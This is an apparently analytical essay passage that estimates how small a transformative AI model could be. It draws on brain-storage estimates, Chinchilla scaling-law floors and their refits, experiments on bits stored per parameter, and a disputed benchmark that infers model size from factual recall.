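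Landauer estimated that people remember close to two bits a second, whatever the kind of material. Over a lifetime, this gives somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. He also tried other methods, one of which multiplied the estimated number of dictionary words Stanford students knew by 30 to 50 bits per word. Mollica and Piantadosi report that all his methods gave around 10⁹ bits.

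Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, took a similar approach but asked how fast people can take in information and act on it. An expert typist produces two words a second, at five letters a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is 10 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in 18 bits a second. The rates for the twelve activities they list, including Tetris and reading, range from 5 to 50 bits a second.

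These rates count only differences that change the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing to the typist's rate because it does not change the text.

A person who learned 10 bits a second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting anything, would accumulate about 3×10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 GB. Zheng and Meister add at most 0.8 GB for what the genome specifies, and conclude that a brain never needs to store more than about 5 GB. Their total is far higher than Landauer's mainly because they assume people learn faster and without breaks.

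Peek's reported feat is hard to reconcile with this rate. Nine thousand books of a million letters each contain about 9×10⁹ bits, which would take 28 years to learn at 10 bits a second. Even at 45 bits a second, the fastest reading speed in Zheng and Meister's list, it would take more than six years. Either Peek learned much faster than memory champions or the story has been exaggerated. Zheng and Meister consider the evidence for photographic memory weak at best, since anyone who had it would win the memory contests.

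The limit of 5 GB could still be too low if people learn a great deal without being aware of it. The senses deliver about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. Zheng and Meister argue that the brain keeps hardly any of this, and give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a world where the orientations of edges spanned only 40 degrees instead of 180. Adapting fully to that change takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

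But edge direction is one simple property, and the brain can apply what it learns about it across the whole field of view. Learning to recognise thousands of faces and voices may take far more information. Landauer's tests can't be used to estimate how much because, as Merkle notes, he did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle.

### What synapse sizes show

Measurements of synapses give totals thousands of times higher. Many synapses sit on tiny bumps called spines, and a spine with a larger head generally has a stronger synapse. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses.

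They looked for places where one axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, connected twice to the same dendrite. If the brain sets synapse strengths precisely, the two synapses should have grown to the same size, because they had received the same signals. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the head volumes were nearly identical, with a typical standard deviation of 8% of the mean. Across all the spines, the largest heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest.

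These two figures determine the number of bits. With 8% noise, neighbouring sizes must differ by about 17% for an ideal observer to tell them apart 69% of the time, a common standard in perception experiments. About 26 steps of 17% cover a 60-fold range, and choosing one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits.

Later work has found similar or lower figures. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the rat data by sorting the spines into size classes. They found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per spine. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, a 2023 comparison of several mammals, found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine and attributed the difference to its method of estimation. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would store 24 terabytes at 1.9 bits per synapse and 59 terabytes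 at 4.7 bits.

Both totals extrapolate from small pieces of tissue to a whole human brain, and both assume that the brain can use every distinguishable synapse size. Bartol and colleagues point out that synapses often fail to transmit a spike, so no single spike can reveal a synapse's exact strength. They calculate that setting a strength this precisely requires averaging over several minutes of activity.

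*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting the possible states of a synapse gives an upper limit on storage, which only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach. A real network must retrieve memories through noisy spikes. Theory also suggests that large networks store less per synapse. In the models that *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses, once the number of synapses is large, adding more lowers the capacity of each.

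The pattern of connections can store information too. According to *Cellular computation and cognition*, the wiring of the cortex could in principle hold 10²⁰ bits if any of its 10¹⁰ neurons could connect to any other. If each neuron can make or break connections with only ten others, the figure drops to 10¹¹ bits. These estimates differ by a factor of a billion, so they don't usefully limit how much the brain could store.

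### Capacity and content

The estimates differ by orders of magnitude mainly because some measure capacity, the amount of information the brain's possible states could hold, while others measure content, the useful information it does hold.

| Estimate | Total | Bits per synapse | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer, 1986 | A few hundred megabytes | About 0.00001 | Content that memory tests can detect |
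| Zheng and Meister | 5 GB | 0.0004 | The most content that could get in over 100 years |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB or less | 0.001 | Content, by comparison with GPT-3 |
| Byrnes, corrected in 2024 | 100 GB or less | 0.01 | Content, allowing for savants |
| *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, lowest figure | 24 TB | 1.9 | Capacity |
| Bartol and colleagues | 59 TB | 4.7 | Capacity |

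Landauer distinguished stored information from capacity in the title of his 1988 reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Byrnes admitted in 2024 that he had been sloppy about this distinction. His example is a model with 100 billion parameters trained on a single token, which has enormous capacity but contains almost no useful information.

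The commenter who had questioned Byrnes's third step thought capacity was the more relevant quantity. A brain may have to process its experiences into a much bulkier form before it can act on them quickly, as some programs store extra data to save time later. If so, a network with room only for the content would not work well enough.

Byrnes replied that a synapse count probably overstates the brain's capacity as well, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. In one model of the cortex, ten neighbouring synapses have to fire together to have any effect, so they act as a single connection. Similarly, a computer chip that stores every bit in three places to guard against errors has only a third of the capacity its number of memory cells suggests.

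Redundancy of this kind would explain much of the gap, but the direct evidence for it is mixed. Zheng and Meister say the spare capacity leaves room for "massive redundancy", but they find little sign that the brain keeps duplicate neurons. In the primate retina, one neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field, with hardly any overlap. Neurons that are not exact copies of each other could still carry some of the same information.

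Content sets the lower bound on the smallest possible size, and capacity matters only if using the information requires extra room. The smallest trainable size also depends on capacity, because training usually works better with spare parameters. A system that keeps learning on the job might need some of that spare capacity permanently. Byrnes expects powerful AI to learn this way, but he guesses that the spare capacity matters for less than 1% of the signals that pass through the brain's synapses.

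### Whether compact storage costs more computation

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI timelines and the efficiency of the brain, accepts that the brain's information content is probably far below 10¹⁴ bytes, but argues that this has little to do with the size of an efficient circuit. A network can store a three-dimensional scene compactly, but it may have to use all its parameters to work out the colour of a single point. A large lookup table takes up far more space but finds the colour in a few steps. By the same logic, compressing the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses into 10¹¹ bits would greatly increase the computation needed for each thought. Cannell expected training a human-level AI to take about 1,000 graphics cards, because of the memory it would need rather than the arithmetic.

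Byrnes replies that if Cannell is right, the brain should get much more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He compares one thought, lasting perhaps 0.3 seconds, with one forward and backward pass through GPT-3. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of it would use 3×10¹² FLOP in that time. He estimates that the two passes take 3×10¹¹ FLOP in total, which would make GPT-3 ten times more efficient.

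That estimate probably overstates GPT-3's advantage. At the usual six operations per parameter for each training token, the double pass takes about 10¹² FLOP, which reduces GPT-3's lead to a factor of three. Cannell calculated that the two were roughly equal. He added that the brain's language areas learn from perhaps a hundred times less data than GPT-3 did, and may need their extra synapses to do so. These comparisons give no evidence that the brain's bulky storage saves much computation, though they depend on treating one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to one human thought.

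Another commenter on the essay, an engineer who works on AI chips, argued that parallel hardware needs many copies of the same information, because each processor running a program at the same time needs a copy in its own memory. He estimated the brain's total at 68 terabytes, assuming one byte per connection. Byrnes replied that existing networks handle language, speech, images and movement with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than that.

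Cannell also found it implausible that GPT-3 holds a hundred times more linguistic information than an adult, since people are more capable. Byrnes thinks people's advantage comes from how they learn and work things out, so it isn't evidence that they store more knowledge. But the ability to work things out may itself be learned and stored, as general lessons from a lifetime of varied experience. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but mostly wrong, and he doesn't give his reasons. If it is mostly right, his comparison with GPT-3 leaves out some of the information that matters most for science.

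### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, suggested in a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review* that large language models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. He said that the brain has 100 trillion connections and the models have a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. By his figures, GPT-4 held at least 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a human brain.

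This comparison counts mainly the kind of knowledge that people write down. It leaves out what the brain knows about seeing, moving and judging what other people want. A language model can also read more text than a person could get through in thousands of lifetimes, so it can learn with few connections, whereas a child has many synapses and little time. Hinton's figures are therefore good evidence that a network far smaller than the brain can hold more facts than a person does, but they don't show that a network of that size could learn a new job from as little experience as a person needs.

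## What scaling laws imply about a minimum size

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a language model's performance to its size and training data. Solving the formula for size gives the smallest model that could reach a chosen level of performance, without relying on a comparison with the brain. But the answer depends heavily on how researchers fit the formula, and nobody knows what level of performance would be transformative.

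### From the loss law to a floor

The usual measure of performance is the loss, a model's average surprise at the next token. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of *e*⁻², or about 14%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this law to their losses:

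*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because the next word isn't always predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data.

With unlimited data the third term disappears. Solving what is left for *N* gives the floor:

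*N* = (*A*/(*L* − *E*))^(1/α)

According to the law, a smaller model would miss the target loss *L* however long it trained.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the coefficients printed in their paper, Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.083 to its predicted loss and its limited data adds 0.163, which puts the loss 0.247 above *E* before rounding the two terms. The smallest model that could match this loss with unlimited data would have (406.4/0.247)^(1/0.34), or about 2.9 billion, parameters.

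Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these coefficients fit the data badly. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and fitted the law again. Much of the error came from rounding the coefficients, and the original paper's source files contained more precise values. The original fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them.

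| | 2022, as printed | 2022, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Chinchilla's size penalty | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla's data penalty | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Floor for Chinchilla's loss | 2.9 billion | 3.9 billion | 10.7 billion |

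The three versions of the scaling law give the same estimate of how much Chinchilla's limited size adds to its loss, but different estimates of how much its limited training data adds. Training a smaller model for longer can reduce only this data penalty. The refit halves the penalty, so there is much less room to make the model smaller without raising its loss.

The floors also assume infinite data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. With that much data, the smallest model that could match Chinchilla would have about 12 billion parameters by the unrounded 2022 coefficients and 20 billion by the refit. The two fits therefore differ less for models that someone could train than at the theoretical limit.

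### How fragile the floor is

Even the refit leaves a wide margin of error in the floor. Its standard error for *E* is 0.03, and moving *E* by that much in either direction, with the target loss and the other coefficients unchanged, gives floors from 6 billion to 20 billion parameters.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of published training runs, including the Besiroglu reconstruction, and looked for alternative coefficients that fit each set at least as well as the standard procedure's. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in their estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss. Some of that spread came from imperfect fitting, but on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed 75-fold.

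The form of the law is also in doubt. The Chinchilla law adds the two penalties. In a coupled law, the larger penalty dominates, so the loss depends mostly on whichever of size and data is scarcer. *Skaling* (2026) reports that on one large set of runs, a coupled law cut the error in predicting bigger models by about two thirds, and the error in predicting longer training by about half. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) fits another coupled law, in which *E* is only 0.5. By its coefficients, the floor for a model with Chinchilla's size and data is about 21 billion parameters. The fit used different text, and its largest model had 271 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation too.

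Researchers disagree about whether the irreducible loss, *E*, is far above zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two laws to models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla form gave a substantial *E*, while a newer form, Farseer, gave one close to zero. The paper favours the lower figure for models that can take in a lot of context, because long stretches of code are almost fully determined by what comes before them.

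None of this undermines the Chinchilla law's best-known advice, which is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter to reach a given loss with the least compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice holds up when the analysis changes. The best ratio lies in the middle of the range experimenters have tested, whereas the floor depends on what happens with infinite data.

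### Why more data does not fully replace size

The evidence that a floor exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular value. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers a geometric explanation. A language model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions (the width of its internal signal), so the concepts overlap and interfere. In a simple model, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. If depth increases in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width. That would make the exponent α about one third, close to the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.35.

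Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied which abilities small models miss. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks, varying how often each task appeared and how complex it was. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. In a simplified version of the experiment, small networks could have represented the solutions, but training kept reusing the same neurons for common tasks, so the networks lost the little they learned from each example of a rare task before the next one appeared.

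The floor in the loss law therefore sets the smallest trainable size for one network design and one mixture of data, not the smallest possible size. A developer who made the important rare tasks common in training could probably fit them into a smaller model.

Changing a model's design can also lower the minimum size. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so it does more computation with each parameter. In *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), a looped model with 136 million parameters did slightly better than an ordinary one with 238 million after 12.5 billion training tokens, and almost exactly as well after 100 billion. Sparse models and distillation also change the relation between size and loss, and have their own scaling laws.

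### Critical model size

Long before a model reaches the minimum size, shrinking it further takes too much training computation. Harm de Vries's *Go smol or go home* (2023) uses the 2022 law to calculate how much extra computation a model needs to reach a given loss if it is smaller than the compute-optimal size, which needs the least. A model at 75% of the optimal size needs 2.8% more computation, and one at half the size needs 20% more. At 30%, which de Vries calls the critical model size, the computation doubles. For example, a model with 5.6 billion parameters trained on 6.1 trillion tokens could reach the same loss as one with 18.7 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens. De Vries describes the critical size as a region of diminishing returns rather than a hard threshold, and warns that the 2022 runs did not cover small models trained for a long time.

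The blog Educating Silicon repeated his calculation with the 2024 refit, which makes shrinking more expensive:

| Share of optimal size | Training computation | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | 1× |
| 50% | 1.26× | 2.5× |
| 30% | 2.66× | 8.9× |
| 25% | 4.62× | 18.5× |
| 20% | 15.4× | 77× |

If the scaling law holds, a smaller model can match the loss of a compute-optimal one by training on more data, but only down to a fixed share of its size. At the compute-optimal point, the data penalty is α/β times the size penalty, so the smallest possible share is (1 + α/β)^(−1/α), or about 10% with the 2022 coefficients and 15% with the refit. Extra data alone can therefore make the model at most seven to ten times smaller. Any larger reduction has to come from better data, designs or training methods.

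Developers now routinely train small models on far more data than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues collected the sizes and token counts of 257 models. Among dense models with 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter, about 50 times Chinchilla's ratio. According to Educating Silicon's table, a model trained on that many tokens per parameter is 25% to 30% of the optimal size for its loss. The typical small model is therefore already at about de Vries's critical size, and training on more data of the same kind would allow only a slightly smaller model to reach the same loss.

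Developers do this to reduce the cost of running models. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* traces the change to the surge in demand after ChatGPT, when serving users became a large part of a model's total cost. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that if a model will attempt each question many times, training a small model for longer can be the best use of a budget that covers both training and answering.

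### The missing target

The loss law can give a minimum size for transformative AI only if we know the loss of a transformative model, which nobody has measured. Loss on web text is also an uncertain guide to ability. De Vries pointed out that two models with the same loss may not have the same capabilities.

Epoch AI tried to supply the missing number with its Direct Approach. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assumed that a model is at least as competent as a person if an expert can't tell their work apart. The gap between a model's loss and the irreducible loss, *L* − *E*, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge about whether the person or the model wrote it. To be 90% sure, a judge who starts undecided needs about ln 9, or 2.2, units of evidence. Chinchilla's gap was 0.23 by the unrounded 2022 coefficients, so an ideal judge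 would reach that confidence after about ten tokens.

Human judges need more text than an ideal judge because they miss most of the small statistical clues. Barnett and Besiroglu represented this with a slowdown factor, the ratio of the two amounts of text. They had no data on it, so they polled Epoch's staff, whose median guess was 53. With that factor, a human expert would need about 500 tokens to distinguish Chinchilla's writing from a person's.

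The target gap also depends on how long a model must go undetected. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* takes scientific research as the transformative task and starts from the length of a typical paper, about 5,600 tokens. This gives a target gap of 53 × 2.2/5,600, or about 0.021, which is at most a tenth of Chinchilla's.

For that target, the floor formula gives 4.4 trillion parameters with the unrounded 2022 coefficients and 3.5 trillion with the refit. This agreement is misleading, because the guesses behind the target affect the result far more than the coefficients do. Epoch's 80% range for the required length ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and its staff's guesses for the slowdown mostly fell between 10 and 290. Together, the easiest values give a floor of about 1.4 billion parameters, but Chinchilla had already met that target and was not transformative. The hardest values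 give more than 10¹⁹ parameters.

Even with a precise target, the 3.5 to 4.4 trillion parameters would be an upper bound on the smallest trainable size, and only if the scaling law still holds far beyond the range of the experiments. Being indistinguishable from a human expert is sufficient for competence but not necessary. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of Go, where a program can play very well and still be easy to tell from a human player. Similarly, a smaller model might do excellent science in a style nobody would mistake for a person's.

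Epoch used the method to bound training computation rather than size, and called the result a soft upper bound because someone may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less computation than imitating people's writing. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* used this kind of reasoning to put a hard upper bound at about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, with a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ for the methods of 2022. A computation budget doesn't determine a model's size, because 10³⁰ FLOP could train a model with 100 trillion parameters on 1.7 quadrillion tokens or one with a trillion parameters on 170 quadrillion tokens.

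### The brain as a large network with little data

The loss law also suggests that the brain has so many synapses because it trains briefly. Cannell argues that capability depends mainly on total training computation, which is roughly a network's size multiplied by its training time. If so, a small network that trains for a long time, such as a language model, can match a large one that trains briefly, such as a brain.

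Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, has made a similar argument using the Chinchilla ratio. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 100 trillion parameters should train on 2 quadrillion tokens. A person taking in four tokens a second, about reading speed, would need 16 million years. Early humans did not live nearly long enough to benefit from that much learning. On this view, the brain is large because experience is scarce, and a model with plenty of data could do the same work with far fewer parameters.

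Byrnes came to the argument through a puzzle about training costs, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. For AI, Karnofsky had put the same ratio at several hundred million. If evolution cut human training short, that would explain the difference. Byrnes thinks there is probably some truth in this, but doubts that it is most of the explanation, for three reasons:

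- **Capacity:** he thinks the brain's memory capacity is much smaller than the argument requires.
- **Skill plateaus:** people's skills tend to level off with practice, whereas a network short of data should keep improving as more arrives. He admits that other changes with age make this evidence hard to read.
- **Different learning rules:** the cortex probably learns so differently from a transformer that the Chinchilla law would not apply to it even approximately.

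The first reason weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Even if the network were 100 to 1,000 times smaller, the factor Byrnes suggests for redundant synapses, its ideal training time would still be 16,000 to 160,000 years.

The third is the strongest, and applying the law to a brain shows why. A person who takes in four tokens a second for 20 years receives about 2.5 billion tokens. By the refit, a network with 100 trillion parameters trained on that much text would do no better than one with about 110 million parameters and unlimited data. No language model with 110 million parameters comes close to an adult's abilities. Extra size also saves little data under this law. Educating Silicon calculates that even a model a thousand times larger than the optimal one needs about 16% as many tokens, a sixfold saving at most. Chinchilla was trained on more than 500 times as many tokens as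 the 20-year-old receives.

Other work on scaling gives even less reason to expect great size to help when data is scarce. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), only the larger of the two penalties counts, so adding parameters to a network that is short of data does not improve it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that an infinitely large network with finite training should do no better than an untrained one. The experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues contain a hint of this. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five of these runs from their refit because the losses were far higher than the law predicted. All five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, compared with 0.000025 for the brain in this example.

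Text may be the wrong measure of experience, since people learn from much more than words. To reach the Chinchilla ratio in 20 years, a brain with 100 trillion parameters would have to take in the equivalent of about 3 million tokens every second. The senses take in a billion bits a second, which might be more than enough if all of it counted. But most of that input is repetitive, and nobody knows how to convert it into tokens.

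If Cannell and Shulman are right, the size a model needs depends on how it has to learn. A model trained for its job beforehand on trillions of tokens could be much smaller than a brain, but one that has to learn a new science from a few months of experience might need many of the brain's extra parameters. We can't use the loss law to estimate how many, because it describes transformers, which use extra parameters far less effectively than the brain would have to for Cannell and Shulman to be right.

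## How many facts a parameter can hold

The brain provides no lower bound on parameter count, and refitting the loss law moves its lower bound by billions of parameters. Stored facts give a firmer bound because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out by reasoning. As with the directory of random digits, a network needs at least *K*/*b* parameters of *b* bits each to reproduce *K* bits that it can neither derive nor look up.

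### Why the bound holds

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this bound for networks that must be able to learn any possible table of people and their attributes. An attribute with *V* possible values contributes log₂ *V* bits per person. In the paper's experiments, each invented person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, or about 31 bits in total. A table of a million such people therefore needs at least about 2 million 16-bit parameters.

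The proof has to cover every possible table. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) points out that a designer could build one particular table into the program around the parameters, so the network would need no parameters to store it. Real facts also overlap, since a person's nationality helps predict their age. This reduces the bits per fact, but the storage required still grows in proportion to the number of facts.

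Trained networks store far less than 16 bits per parameter. Dividing *K* by 16 bits gives a proven but low floor for the smallest possible size. Dividing it by the density that real training achieves gives a higher floor, but only for the smallest trainable size.

### Experiments on storage

Allen-Zhu and Li measured that density with biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and gender, and inserted these into English sentence templates. Apart from the name, each biography held about 48 bits of information. The data sets covered 10,000 to 10 million people, and the networks, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, had 1 million to 500 million parameters. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how many bits a network had stored from how well it predicted the words that stated those facts.

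When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. Networks that had to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost everything. Even removing the feed-forward layers made little difference. After some further training on questions, the networks could answer new ones about people who had appeared only in the biographies, so they had not just memorised sentences.

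With less training, at 100 exposures per fact, the figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Worthless text reduced capacity more. When it made up seven eighths of the training data, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text, as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training on random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. They trained networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on ever larger sets of sequences, and calculated how much each network had stored from how much it could compress its training data. The stored total rose with the size of the data set until it reached a ceiling,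 which gave the 3.6-bit figure. They call this a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best parameter values.

Extra training may explain part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained their networks for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. A network with 7 million parameters, trained on a data set just large enough to fill it, would have seen every sequence more than 50,000 times. The tasks also differ, since a network trained on biographies must learn English sentences as well as the facts in them.

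Other experiments confirm that the figure depends on the task. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested an adapter, a small set of new parameters added to a finished model, and measured 2.0 bits per parameter on one model, though the adapter's full capacity may be higher. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter when networks memorised random labels. In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, small networks needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact, or roughly 1 bit per parameter.

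| Experiment | What the networks stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random token sequences, in an adapter | 2.0 or more |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Houliston and colleagues | Facts about people, 95% recalled | About 1 |
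| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |

The best-supported estimate for facts that a model has to use is 2 bits per parameter, and 3.6 is optimistic. All the networks tested were small, though, and nobody has run such an experiment on one with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Precision and memory

Storing each parameter at higher precision adds little capacity. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of trained networks to 8 bits without losing any facts, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

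Training at low precision from the start might avoid that loss. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested this on similar biographies with networks of 2.5 million to 50 million parameters. Ternary networks, whose main parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1, kept 36% of the capacity of a 16-bit network at the smallest size and 6% at the largest. Most of this loss did not show up in the usual measures of quality. The larger networks learned the facts but lost most of them late in training. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps raised capacity 2.7-fold to 4.3-fold. The low figures are therefore due more to unstable training than to a limit on ternary parameters, which could in theory hold up to 1.58 bits each.

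*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes a related symptom: after heavy rounding, small language models still write rare words they can no longer define. The paper suggests that a model stores rarely seen knowledge with less redundancy, so rounding destroys that knowledge first.

### Facts that a network could derive

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 20 million to 500 million parameters on real facts, mainly from a table of 10 million companies. The networks had to answer questions such as when a company was founded. The researchers defined a network's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on while still getting at least 95% of them exactly right. Capacity rose in proportion to the number of parameters. It also rose with the number of passes through the data, levelling off at about 1,000.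 With fewer than about 35 passes, the networks memorised almost nothing accurately.

Lu and colleagues found the same straight line with Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. Extending it, they estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would take a trillion parameters, or 67 per fact, and 100 passes through the data. That network would be thousands of times larger than any they trained. The biography experiments give a similar estimate if we assume that each fact has 100 million possible answers. Each fact then holds 27 bits, so at 1 bit per parameter the whole database would need 400 billion parameters.

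Lu and colleagues also found that networks use space to store many facts that could be derived from others. Learning who runs each company and which company each person runs took about as much space as learning two unrelated sets of facts. The same happened with the difference between two companies' longitudes, which follows from the longitudes themselves. The networks saved space only in special cases, such as a company's type and the code for that type. A trained network therefore needs more parameters than the bound requires.

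### Estimating the size of released models from what they recall

If facts take up a fixed amount of space, we should be able to estimate a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, used this idea in 2026 to build a benchmark called Incompressible Knowledge Probes. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the founding year of a polytechnic in Indramayu, Indonesia. The tiers are based on six reference models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not.

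Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. In the latest version of the work it is

share of questions answered = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score. For sparse models, size means total parameters. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5.

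The benchmark shows no clear sign that newer models fit more facts into the same number of parameters. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other research suggests that the size needed for a given score on general benchmarks halves about every three and a half months. At that pace, recall would have risen by 1.3 points a month. Scores at a fixed size did rise by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. Letting a model reason before answering added only 2.3 points to recall on average, and nothing in the hardest tier.

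This is what we would expect if parameters can hold only a limited number of facts but developers keep finding better ways to teach reasoning. It doesn't prove that the models have reached that limit, because developers may have had no reason to train them heavily on obscure facts, such as the founding dates of little-known colleges.

### The dispute over closed models

Li then read the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep them secret. An earlier version of the work put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two independent researchers reran the analysis and found two serious problems:

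- **An undocumented floor:** the scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and the paper said that a model's score in a tier could fall below zero. The code rounded negative scores up to zero. This helped small models, which guess more, and so flattened the line. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model.
- **Faulty questions:** they flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. Many asked about a researcher who shares a name with another researcher.

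Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. The corrected line fit the data less closely and was not clearly better at the top end. For Kimi K2.5, an open model with about 1 trillion parameters, the original method gave 3.1 trillion and the corrected one gave 0.7 trillion. The researchers did not trust the 1.5 trillion figure and presented it as evidence that the method is too sensitive to small choices.

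Li accepted the criticism. He had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and said he had known it was premature when he posted it. He showed that the estimate for GPT-5.5 could range from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters under different reasonable scoring choices, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of a closed model. The latest version no longer penalises wrong answers, so the floor has no effect. It also drops 89 faulty questions and reports ranges.

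| Model | Earlier version | Reanalysis | Latest version, with 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) |
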